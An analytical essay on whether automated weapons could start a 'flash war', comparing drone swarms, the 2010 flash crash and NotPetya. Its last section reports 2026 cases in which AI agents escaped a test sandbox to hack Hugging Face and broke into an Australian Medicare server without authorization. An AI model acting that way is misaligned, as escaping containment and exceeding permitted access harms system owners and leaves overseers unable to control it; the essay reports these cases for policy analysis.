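# The skeptical case against flash war scenarios

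## What a flash war is and why skeptics doubt it

A flash war is a war that interacting automated systems start, or sharply widen, before people can understand what is happening and stop it. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms worsened a fall of nearly 10% in an American stock index within minutes. No flash war has happened. Some researchers treat the possibility as a reason to ban or limit autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Other analysts think a flash war is improbable, for reasons that concern armies and politicians more than machines.

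A made-up case shows what the two camps disagree about. Two rival states each keep a few dozen armed drones over the same strait during a dispute about an island. The software on both sides may defend its group without human approval, because a missile at that range would arrive before an operator could respond. Sunlight flashes off one drone's wing, the other side's software classifies the flash as a rocket motor, and a drone fires. The group under attack shoots back at every aircraft within reach, and nearby missile batteries that share its sensor data join in. Three minutes later, both sides have lost most of their drones, and one has lost a patrol boat with eleven sailors aboard. The commanders ashore know their losses but have no reliable account of who shot first, and their governments are calling.

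Military writers divide war into a tactical level of single engagements, such as the shooting over the strait, an operational level of campaigns, and a strategic level of decisions about war, peace and nuclear use. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict past a limit that at least one side thinks important. For most governments, the loss of a crewed boat would pass such a limit. People who worry about flash war fear that a tactical error could have strategic consequences before anyone at the strategic level has had time to think.

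How much time people have to act depends on their role in controlling the weapon. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, described three roles in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches and can stop the machine. A person out of the loop can neither approve an attack nor stop the machine in time. In practice, a person can be officially on the loop but effectively out of it. An officer watching the strait on a screen would be in that position for those three minutes, because a supervisor needs time to notice a fault, understand it and act.

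The distinction between accidental, inadvertent and deliberate war also matters to the skeptics' case, because an argument can rule out an accidental flash war without ruling out an inadvertent one. An accidental war begins without any leader having decided to fight it. Leaders authorize an inadvertent war during a crisis, although neither side wanted or expected it at the start. In a deliberate war, at least one side's leaders set out to fight. If the shooting over the strait spread on its own until the two states were at war, the war would be accidental. If the leaders, angry and badly informed, ordered reprisals, it would be inadvertent.

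### Where the idea comes from

Scharre's 2016 report is more about accidents than wars. Scharre defines effective control over an autonomous system as the ability to predict how it will behave in its surroundings and to correct it when it misbehaves. A system's "damage potential" is the harm it could do before anyone corrects it, so it grows with the hazard of the task and the time correction takes. A person in the loop keeps that time short, since the weapon stops after each engagement. Without that person, a faulty weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software might have the same fault.

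Better testing and training would make such failures rarer, but Scharre doubts that they could end them. He draws on Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", which argues that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, some combination of small faults will eventually get past every safeguard. War adds an enemy who hides its own algorithms, feeds the system false data and exploits any behavior it can predict. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange, but in war, Scharre wrote, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Two years later, in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he named this danger "flash war" and warned that it would be far worse than a flash crash.

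*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, gives the fullest early account of how a crisis might turn into a flash war. It starts from the Cold War idea of crisis stability, the degree to which weapons leave leaders free to wait. Altmann and Sauer picture swarms of autonomous weapons close together in a severe political crisis. The control software must react to signs of attack within a split second, either by evading or by shooting first, because a swarm that reacts too late may be destroyed. A sudden maneuver, a malfunction or sun glint could then set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can test the encounter in advance, since each would need the other's software.

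Altmann and Sauer cite a 2011 case as evidence that interacting algorithms can escalate out of control. The pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. This is weak support for a flash war, because the price took weeks to climb, nobody bought the book, and one seller eventually noticed. Their Cold War comparison is better. American and Soviet warning systems produced false alarms of nuclear attack several times, and people double-checked and held back, partly because bombers and missiles took between ten minutes and several hours to arrive. Altmann and Sauer argue that without that time, people would no longer be able to check. They accept that swarms would escalate in this way only against an enemy that also had autonomous weapons.

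Scharre (2016) and Altmann and Sauer (2017) wrote about weapons that hardly existed yet. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which ten drones that picked their own targets killed at least two combatants. Skeptics can therefore no longer reasonably dismiss flash war on the grounds that the weapons are imaginary. Still, drones attacking soldiers are a different case from two automated forces shooting at each other.

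Scharre concedes a good deal to skeptics who doubt that a military would field such forces, given the risks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Scharre said that senior American officers want people in the loop and have a healthy skepticism of machines that sometimes get things wrong. But Scharre worries that competition may override those preferences. If one side's weapons react faster, the other side may have to match them or lose, even if it would rather not. Scharre compared this to high-frequency trading, where firms had to speed up because their rivals did. People who cite this forecast tend to leave out that Scharre expects fighting at machine speed across a whole front to take several decades to arrive, and thinks that militaries keep real choices about how they adopt the technology.

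A cruder version of the competitive argument requires only that states be impatient. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre denied that military AI competition meets the usual definition of an arms race, but warned that states which believe they are in a race may skimp on testing. The concern has persisted. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Kanaka Rajan and colleagues listed unanticipated escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar environments, and the erosion of human oversight among the main risks of AI-guided weapons.

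### Four grounds for doubt

Skeptics rarely set out their case in one place. It consists of four claims, which different people hold with different degrees of confidence.

The control claim is that militaries and leaders will not hand over strategic decisions. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026), an American writer on war and technology, argues that nobody expects a president to let software choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and that politicians usually trust their own judgment. Autocrats guard their authority even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a nuclear launch. Armed forces would also gain little from handing over nuclear decisions, because AI helps them repeatedly find and hit moving targets, while most nuclear targets are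 large and chosen in advance.

This is a strong argument because it relies on leaders' self-regard rather than their wisdom. But it covers only nuclear launch, the decision furthest removed from events in the strait. Singer agrees that militaries want AI for fast conventional fighting, and expects opposing military AIs to meet for the first time in a live, high-stakes confrontation where "miscalculation is almost certain". Someone who doubts that machines will be allowed to launch nuclear weapons can therefore still be quite worried about the conventional fighting that would come several steps earlier.

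Some skeptics argue that autonomy will stay in tactical functions, where errors stay small. Experience offers some support for this. Since at least the 1980s, warships and air defense batteries have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that come in too fast for a crew to handle. These systems have caused some deaths but no wars. They sit in fixed positions or on ships and trailers, mostly target objects rather than people, and operate within tight limits.

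Robert Work is the best-placed advocate of the tactical claim. As US deputy secretary of defense, he said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. But his rule selects functions by speed, and errors in fast functions can still be large. The fastest functions are also the ones through which a flash war would run. Altmann and Sauer report that Work added a large reservation, that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

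Skeptics also argue that no side wants weapons whose behavior it cannot predict. This argument doesn't rely on law or ethics, because an erratic swarm endangers its owner first. Even Altmann and Sauer, who are not skeptics and favor a ban, note that autonomous weapons could kill friendly troops too fast for anyone to intervene, which gives militaries a reason to keep people in the chain of decision as a fail-safe.

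The claim that militaries won't use weapons they can't predict explains well why a competent military would reject an unreliable weapon. It is less useful for cases where two weapons, each reliable alone, produce something unexpected together. A military can learn on a test range how its own drones behave, but not how they will behave against an enemy's drones, because it doesn't have the enemy's software.

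The political-choice claim is that escalation to war requires political decisions that machines do not make. Zachary Burdette, Karl P. Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND, an American research institute, argue for it in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In RAND's summary, leaders choose war in four of the six pathways, because AI gives them an edge they want to use, a rival is about to gain one, they expect to lose less by fighting, or upheaval at home makes a foreign enemy convenient. The other two pathways are closer to flash war. AI might take unintended military actions through accident or loss of control, or give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

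The RAND researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders have tended to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management channels limit the damage when something goes wrong. By this argument, a burst of shooting between drones in the strait would be the kind of incident governments have absorbed before, and it would become a war only if someone in government wanted to keep fighting.

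It is probably the best of the four arguments, though it is narrower than it may look. Its conclusion is limited to major wars caused directly, which leaves room for smaller wars and for a machine incident that worsens an existing quarrel. The record of restraint also comes largely from crises in which leaders had hours or days to decide.

Decision speed is how fast a side can choose an action, and weapon speed is how fast its weapons reach a target. Hypersonic glide weapons maneuver around sensors and are detected late, which by Singer's figures cuts the time for judging a nuclear warning from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under that pressure tend to settle on the first ideas suggested. Singer calls the result a "Flash War," but unlike in Scharre's version, people make every decision, and make them badly, so the political-choice claim is true of such a war but doesn't rule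 it out.

### The chain of conditions

For the strait incident to end in a war, five things have to go wrong:

1. Automated forces of both sides are in contact, with authority to fire.
2. One of them carries out an attack that is mistaken or that its own commanders do not want.
3. The other side's systems reply automatically.
4. The fighting spreads before people intervene.
5. Leaders who learn what has happened fight on instead of stopping.

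Each of the skeptics' claims challenges some step in the flash war scenario. If the predictability claim is right, the mistaken attack is less likely, and contact between the forces may be too, since cautious militaries would keep them apart. The tactical claim implies that the fighting would spread less, as does the control claim, at least where spreading further would need an order from the top. The political-choice claim concerns the leaders' decision to fight on.

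A chain like this seems at first to favor the skeptic. If, purely for illustration, each of the five steps has a 30% chance of happening, and the steps are independent, meaning that one happening does not make the next more likely, then the chance of all five happening is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, about one in 400. A vivid story that makes each step sound plausible tends to hide how small the combined probability is.

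If a severe crisis raises the probability of every link to 70%, the product is 17%, about seventy times higher, although no single link has much more than doubled. The links may well rise together, because in a crisis both sides move forces forward, which puts them in contact, and set their systems to react sooner, which makes mistakes and replies more likely. Supervisors have more to watch, and leaders are more willing to believe the worst about the other side's first shot. A skeptic can answer that crises also make people careful, and that leaders who fear a war will lower these probabilities by pulling drones back, taking away their authority to fire and calling the other side. The calculation can't determine which effect is stronger, because that depends on how governments behave.

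Averaging the chance at each link before multiplying can understate the risk of war. If nine disputes in ten are calm, with every link at 30%, and one in ten is a severe crisis, with every link at 70%, the overall chance of war per dispute is 1.9%, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the crises. An analyst who first averaged each link, getting 34%, and then multiplied would arrive at 0.45%, about a quarter of the right answer. Repetition also raises the risk. Even if every dispute were calm, with a 0.24% chance of war, a hundred separate disputes would carry a 22% chance of at least one war, which is a version of Perrow's point about rare failures.

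Skeptics can make a stronger argument with the same arithmetic, because one very weak link is enough to make war unlikely. If the first four links stay at their crisis level of 70% and the chance that leaders fight on is 2%, the total drops to about 0.5%. So if the RAND researchers are right about leaders, a skeptic can accept nearly everything Scharre, Altmann and Sauer say about machines and still expect no war. But the 2% would have to apply even to the leaders of the state that lost the patrol boat, with eleven sailors dead and no agreed account of the first shot.

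## The 2010 stock market crash as a model for war

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, lasted about 36 minutes. It bears mainly on the predictability claim, because the programs involved seem to have done what their owners designed them to do. It also bears on the tactical claim, where it partly supports the skeptics, though people who use the comparison rarely mention this.

### Thirty-six minutes of trading

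The standard account of the crash is a 104-page report by the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It starts with the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000 and traded only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

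Prices had swung unusually widely that day, and liquidity, the supply of standing offers to trade near the current price, was falling. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long it took.

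Keeping a seller to 9% of trading volume does not ensure that it won't swamp the market, because volume can be high even when few people want to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts and were soon trading rapidly back and forth. Each trade added to the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Over the whole crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so 9% of it was also nearly eight times as many contracts.

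The fall also spread from futures to shares because arbitrageurs, who profit from small price gaps between markets, bought the cheaper E-Minis and sold the matching shares. By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the E-Mini price had dropped 5.1% in 13 minutes.

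At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

Share prices kept falling after the E-Mini began to recover. According to the SEC's preliminary figures, the Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% at 2:42, then lost a further 5.49% in five minutes. At its low, at 2:47, it was 9.16% below the previous day's close, which was not enough to halt trading across the whole stock market. One share in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-Mini's recovery began. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed trading in Accenture, but according to CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange, orders moved to other venues that may not have coordinated with it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at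 prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, examined records that identify the account behind every E-Mini trade and found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. When these firms' programs detected that a price was about to move, they took the last contracts available at the old price, ahead of slower traders. On calm days this sped up price changes by a few milliseconds and pushed prices in no particular direction. On May 6, when sellers far outnumbered buyers, it made prices fall further.

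This is good evidence about the fast traders, but it doesn't independently confirm the official account, because regulators based part of that account on an early version of the same analysis. Outside researchers also have no access to the code that ran that day, so they cannot replay the afternoon with one program removed, and the cause is still in dispute.

### What people who fear flash war take from it

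The predictability claim is weakest when programs from different organizations interact, and the crash is a real example. The mutual fund could have tested its program for months, and the trading firms knew their own programs well, but nobody had tested all of them together in a falling market. Kirilenko and colleagues describe how unrelated algorithms in different parts of the market can cascade into a market-wide event.

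In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), Nathan Leys, then a law student at Yale, gave two reasons why practice would not make encounters between autonomous weapons predictable. A more adaptable weapon can easily defeat a perfectly predictable one, so a military has to accept some unpredictability to win. And because rivals keep fielding newer systems, lessons from one encounter may not apply to the next. The first reason seriously weakens the skeptics' case. Militaries want to be able to predict how their own weapons will behave, but they also want the enemy to be unable to, and they may not be able to have both.

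In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an American battalion commander, a mathematician and a military ethicist, two of whom have worked in finance, agree with Scharre that nobody in war can halt both sides the way an exchange's circuit breaker halts all its traders. They also doubt that people would slow an escalation. In 2010 investors who saw prices falling sold too, and a commander with minutes to respond to a warning might adopt the machine's judgment.

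The article overstates its case in places. It says the Dow fell more than 9% in five minutes, but more than a third of that fall came earlier. It also calls the fast traders' algorithms the primary drivers of the crash, which is a stronger claim than Kirilenko and colleagues make. Its point about the missing referee still holds after both corrections.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A trade costs almost nothing to make and, unlike a missile strike on a patrol boat, it can be undone. The venues where Accenture had sold for a cent reviewed those trades and canceled them, and Nasdaq announced that it would cancel every trade more than 60% away from the market price.

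This difference makes a flash war worse than a flash crash, but also harder to sustain. Trading programs can pass the same contract back and forth repeatedly, while a drone that has fired its missiles has to return to base for more. Even in Scharre's worst case, a faulty weapon stops when it runs out of ammunition. A fight between automated forces can therefore grow only if new forces keep joining, and each time one does, a person has another chance to refuse.

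A market crash also limits itself, because falling prices attract buyers who think the shares are worth more and who profit by ending the crash. Nobody earns a similar profit by intervening in a firefight. Losses may make leaders more cautious or make them want revenge, and no one can know beforehand which will happen.

A referee's ability to stop the selling on May 6, 2010 depended on how many places an asset traded. E-Mini futures traded on one exchange, so one pause stopped everyone. Shares traded on many, and when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading, the selling moved elsewhere. War is like the second case, but worse, because the opposing sides are trying to destroy each other.

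The success of the five-second pause is therefore a poor guide for armies. Five seconds is too short for anyone to think. Kirilenko and colleagues favor short pauses because they hold back hurried traders while others regroup. A pause also binds all traders at once, so nobody loses by obeying it. An article in Defense One (2015), a news site on military affairs, suggested that a person in the loop could be a "human circuit breaker" for weapons. But that person can stop only one side, and the other side may keep shooting.

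The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes that governments agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the front and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require them to build a circuit breaker into all their military AI. If the metric rose too fast, every system would pause or scale back its attacks while continuing reconnaissance. The article acknowledges that an aggressor might take what it wanted while staying under the threshold, and accepts that defenders might lose some ground if that avoids a larger war.

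Governments seem unlikely to sign this. Each side would have to calculate the metric from its own sensors, and the two results would differ in a confused fight. Neither side could check in time that the other's weapons had paused. The proposal might work better if each military set its own limits on how far its systems may go before they need a new order. Such limits would at least stop one side's machines from widening a fight that the other side's machines had begun.

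The crash also did little lasting harm. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events shake some traders' confidence for a while but probably have little effect on how well markets work. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article puts the losses at about $1 trillion, but most of that value came back within the hour. A skeptic can fairly say that the best-known case of automated systems running out of control never grew beyond a tactical failure. But that was partly because the exchanges could cancel trades and halt the market, and armies can't undo attacks or halt a war in the same way.

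### Decision speed and weapon speed

Another weakness of the comparison with finance is that most weapons have to travel, while an order to sell takes effect almost as soon as a program sends it. *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl 2022), a report for the donor-advisory group Founders Pledge, treated the speed of decisions as one of the main dangers of autonomous weapons. A reader objected in a comment that fast decisions matter only when deciding is the slow part. Flash wars are plausible in short-range fights, cyberattacks, propaganda battles and exchanges with lasers and other directed-energy weapons, but faster algorithms add little when most of the delay is flight time.

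To judge the objection with rough numbers, suppose that officers need two minutes to choose a reply and that software needs one second. The table shows the time until the reply hits its target, using round figures for typical weapons.

| Weapon | Time to reach or destroy the target | People choose the reply | Software chooses the reply | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone, 900 km at 180 km/h | 5 hours | 5 hours 2 minutes | 5 hours | under 1% |
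| Cruise missile, 900 km at 900 km/h | 1 hour | 62 minutes | 60 minutes | 3% |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 6% |
| Small missile between drones 2 km apart | 4 seconds | 124 seconds | 5 seconds | 96% |
| Laser that must stay on its target for 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 123 seconds | 4 seconds | 97% |

For the first three weapons, automation saves almost no time. For the last two, it makes the fight much faster. In ten minutes, officers could exchange about five shots and software about 120. But if each side has thirty drones carrying two missiles each, they have only 120 missiles between them. The two groups over the strait could run out of ammunition before anyone ashore had given an order, and the fight would then continue only if other forces arrived.

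The objection is strongest for nuclear war. If an enemy has launched a few missiles, the reader argued, the defender should want to delay escalation. If the enemy has launched everything, its preparations must have been hard to miss, and retaliation is almost the only choice left. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, doesn't need to retaliate within seconds. It may want to get its bombers into the air and alert its missile defenses, but retaliating faster than the incoming missiles require would mostly raise the risk of acting on a false alarm.

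The first of three problems with this is that warning time can be much shorter than flight time. The curve of the earth can hide a cruise missile flying 30 meters up from a ground radar until it is about 40 km away. At 900 km/h that leaves 160 seconds, and two minutes of human deliberation would use up most of them. Still, the defender only needs to act that quickly to shoot the missile down, which kills nobody on the other side, and can take longer to decide whether to hit back.

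As Scharre said in the 80,000 Hours interview, a government finds it harder to wait if it expects to lose the weapons it would retaliate with. The American and Russian arsenals should survive a first strike, which makes waiting easier, but a large strike could still badly weaken the victim, so both countries have a reason to launch before the missiles land.

The table also leaves out what happens before launch. Software that controlled long-range missiles could order the launch of hundreds of them in a second, and their flight time of half an hour to an hour would help only if someone could recall them. Operators can turn some drones around, but not ballistic missiles. The objection therefore also depends on the claim about human control, because long flight times slow a war only if people still decide when to launch.

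Ruhl accepted the distinction between decision speed and weapon speed, but replied that a flash war could make a slower war more likely. In Ruhl's example, a cyber clash between automated systems accidentally spreads into parts of a country's nuclear command network, and the country mistakes the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. Cyberattacks are a likely source of such a clash because they have no flight time, and the NotPetya attack of 2017 and the AI agent breaches of 2026 show how far a cyberattack can spread.

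This reply is more persuasive than the picture of machines fighting a whole war alone. The automated clash can be small and end before anyone notices it, and the danger comes from its aftermath. But the reply also concedes a good deal, because the larger war in Ruhl's example, though inadvertent, begins only if leaders misread an intrusion and act on the mistake. The political-choice claim therefore applies to it in full. Founders Pledge has grown more worried since then. In its 2026 piece *What happens when war gets automated?*, its head of research said that the catastrophically fast decisions Ruhl forecast may already have come true in American operations in Iran. The piece does not identify any such decision, and one side choosing targets quickly falls short of two automated forces escalating against each other.

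Both sides of the exchange agreed that automation could also give leaders more time. More varied sensors, and software that compares their readings, could expose a false alarm before it reached anyone with authority to launch. Ruhl cautioned that this depends on governments making good choices without being able to see what their rivals have chosen. In the case of the hacked command network, it also depends on whether those sensors still work. Leaders might have hours to decide but no longer trust the information on their screens.

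## The NotPetya cyberattack and the AI agent breaches of 2026

A cyberattack has no flight time, so the objection that most weapons are too slow for a flash war does not apply to it. Scharre made this exception in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a conflict between computer networks could unfold in minutes and that Russian attacks had already taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. He also expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyberspace than on a battlefield, because cyber conflict moves at a pace closer to that of financial trading.

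If the skeptics' claims are wrong, they should therefore fail first in cyberspace. Automated attacks there have already run out of control, and one cost billions of dollars. This record counts against the tactical claim and is mixed on the predictability claim. It supports the political-choice claim, because governments responded with statements, indictments and plans for new laws.

### How NotPetya spread

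On June 27, 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that made the data on Windows computers unreadable and then displayed a ransom demand, although paying did not bring the data back. It entered Ukraine through an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Nearly everyone who files taxes or does business there uses it, according to The Mac Observer's *The Untold Story of Cyberattack NotPetya*. The hackers had broken into the servers that send out M.E.Doc's updates, so computers across the country installed the malware as if it were a routine bug fix.

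After that, NotPetya spread without anyone steering it. It used two tools to do so, according to InsideHook's summary of Andy Greenberg's reporting for Wired. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built and then lost in a leak, let NotPetya run its code on any computer it could reach that lacked a security patch. Mimikatz pulled passwords out of an infected computer's memory, and NotPetya used them to enter other machines, including patched ones. A single unpatched computer could therefore bring down a network of otherwise patched ones. One of Greenberg's sources said of its speed, "By the second you saw it, your data center was already gone."

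The malware spread abroad through network connections between foreign companies and their offices or partners in Ukraine. It reached Germany, Britain, India, the United States and Russia itself. It disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk's loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. In western Pennsylvania, a health system with two hospitals lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week and its administrative computers for almost a month. That health system, a large drug maker and a FedEx subsidiary together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 indictment announcement, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

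CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* reported estimates of the worldwide cost as high as $10 billion. That figure is much less certain than the losses in the indictment. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cited the security firm ESET as placing 80% of the damage in Ukraine, but this is probably a share of infected machines. If it were a share of the cost, Ukraine would have lost about $8 billion, or some 7% of its economic output that year.

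Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors in tactical functions stay small. John Demers, the assistant attorney general who announced the charges, said that Russia had caused unprecedented damage "to pursue small tactical advantages". Physical weapons run out, as the missiles on the drones over the strait would, but every computer that NotPetya infected became another source of infection, and the spread slowed only when it ran short of vulnerable machines.

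The attack also weakens the claim that no side wants weapons whose behavior it cannot predict. The Russian officers either misjudged how far their program would spread or did not much care, and it reached computers in Russia. Scharre offered a reason why attackers might accept such unpredictability. A defender who runs an unpredictable AI system on its own network has to worry that it will do something strange, such as locking out the staff, while an attacker releases its system into other people's networks and can tolerate more risk. The claim is therefore more convincing for weapons that operate among their owner's forces, like the drones, than for weapons that do their damage elsewhere.

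### Eight months to name the attacker

Ukraine blamed Russia almost immediately. The CIA had reached the same conclusion by January 2018, and the British and American governments publicly blamed Russia on February 15, 233 days after the attack. The White House promised "international consequences". Asked what that meant, an official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves", according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). In March the US Treasury sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies and several of their officers, partly over NotPetya. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks.

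No country responded to NotPetya with force, although the victims included companies from several NATO countries and the attacker was a nuclear power. An automated weapon spread beyond its intended target and did enormous harm to countries outside the war, and their leaders responded with sanctions and criminal charges. This is about the strongest support the cyber record offers for the RAND researchers' view of leaders.

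Several things made restraint easy, though. The harm was mostly financial, and the Justice Department's announcement describes a threat to public health in Pennsylvania but no deaths. Russia had aimed at Ukraine, so American and British leaders could see their own losses as spillover. They also had months to decide, partly by choice. American officials suspected Russia before February, but a government that can't yet prove who attacked it has a respectable reason to wait.

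Restraint did not stop the attacks either. According to the Justice Department, the same GRU unit disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea six days before the White House statement, and was still attacking targets in Georgia in 2019. A skeptic can reply that they only claimed such attacks don't lead to war. But if states absorb the attacks and attackers keep launching them, there will be many more chances for one to go badly wrong.

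### MonsterMind and the problem of the wrong target

Officials could spend eight months identifying the attacker because people were deciding how to respond. In an interview published by Wired in August 2014, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a program called MonsterMind that would look for traffic patterns typical of a foreign cyberattack and block the attack automatically. He said it could also fire back with no person involved, so it would not have waited for officials to identify the attacker.

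Snowden objected that attackers can fake where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. What the public knows about MonsterMind comes from his account, and the US government has not confirmed that such a program existed or ever retaliated. His account is evidence that someone in the agency was interested in automatic retaliation, but only weak evidence that a government has adopted it.

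NotPetya makes the objection stronger, because no deception was necessary. The malware spread from victim to victim, so the attacking computer was usually a victim too, often in the same company as its target. A program that struck back at the apparent source would have hit a shipping firm or a hospital that was already infected.

Defense against a cyberattack, like defense against an incoming missile, has to be fast, but retaliation can wait until the attacker is identified. Software can block hostile traffic without damaging anyone else's computers. This supports the control claim, since a cautious government can automate the blocking and leave the counterattack to people. The exception is an attack that the defender can stop only by disabling the machine it comes from. Robert Work included cyberwarfare among the functions in which the United States would delegate authority to machines,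 so his rule would let software respond to such an attack by disabling a computer without knowing for certain who owns it.

### The agents of 2026

Until recently, self-spreading malware had little ability to adapt on its own. Conficker, a worm that troubled the internet for years, had several variants, but people wrote each one. Scharre said in the interview that language models were not yet good enough at software engineering to adapt an attack themselves. He expected them to improve, and they quickly did.

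In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced a breach that "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Hugging Face did not say whose agent it was, but OpenAI disclosed the following week that the agent was one of its own. ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agent had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems in pursuit of the objective OpenAI had given it.

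By then, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government system without the government knowing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

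According to OpenAI's later email to the agency that runs the portal, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or set up lasting access.

OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for public reports of security flaws, and nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

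Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach while in New York for the UN General Assembly and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", since the files held aggregated statistics (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). OpenAI apologized and set up an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

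In November the government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties, including on companies that do not report cyber incidents quickly. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, including one for a new offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quoted Albanese as saying that the direct implications were minor but that "in other areas there might be more serious implications".

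This breach is a weak test of whether such incidents escalate, because Australia had every reason to treat it as a regulatory matter. The agent belonged to a company in the United States, an ally. The company admitted the breach, and the stolen data was of little interest. The case is more useful as evidence of how long a government can fail to notice a breach of its own servers, and how long a company can remain unaware of what its agent did.

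### If the victim had been a rival

No AI agent is publicly known to have run out of control and broken into the government systems of a rival country. The known attacks between rivals are deliberate. On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers with ties to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. The hackers had a tool called Artex that automates attacks and can attack many organizations in rapid succession, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The first political reaction was mild. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, urged the administration to rebuild the federal cybersecurity agency, which has lost staff to job cuts.

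People also directed an earlier campaign, discovered by researchers in June, in which Chinese attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek to rework their exploits and write phishing pages. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) listed government targets in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that cybersecurity was entering a phase of "fully automated attack and defense, and AI versus AI". He named two American models as signs of the change but did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026).

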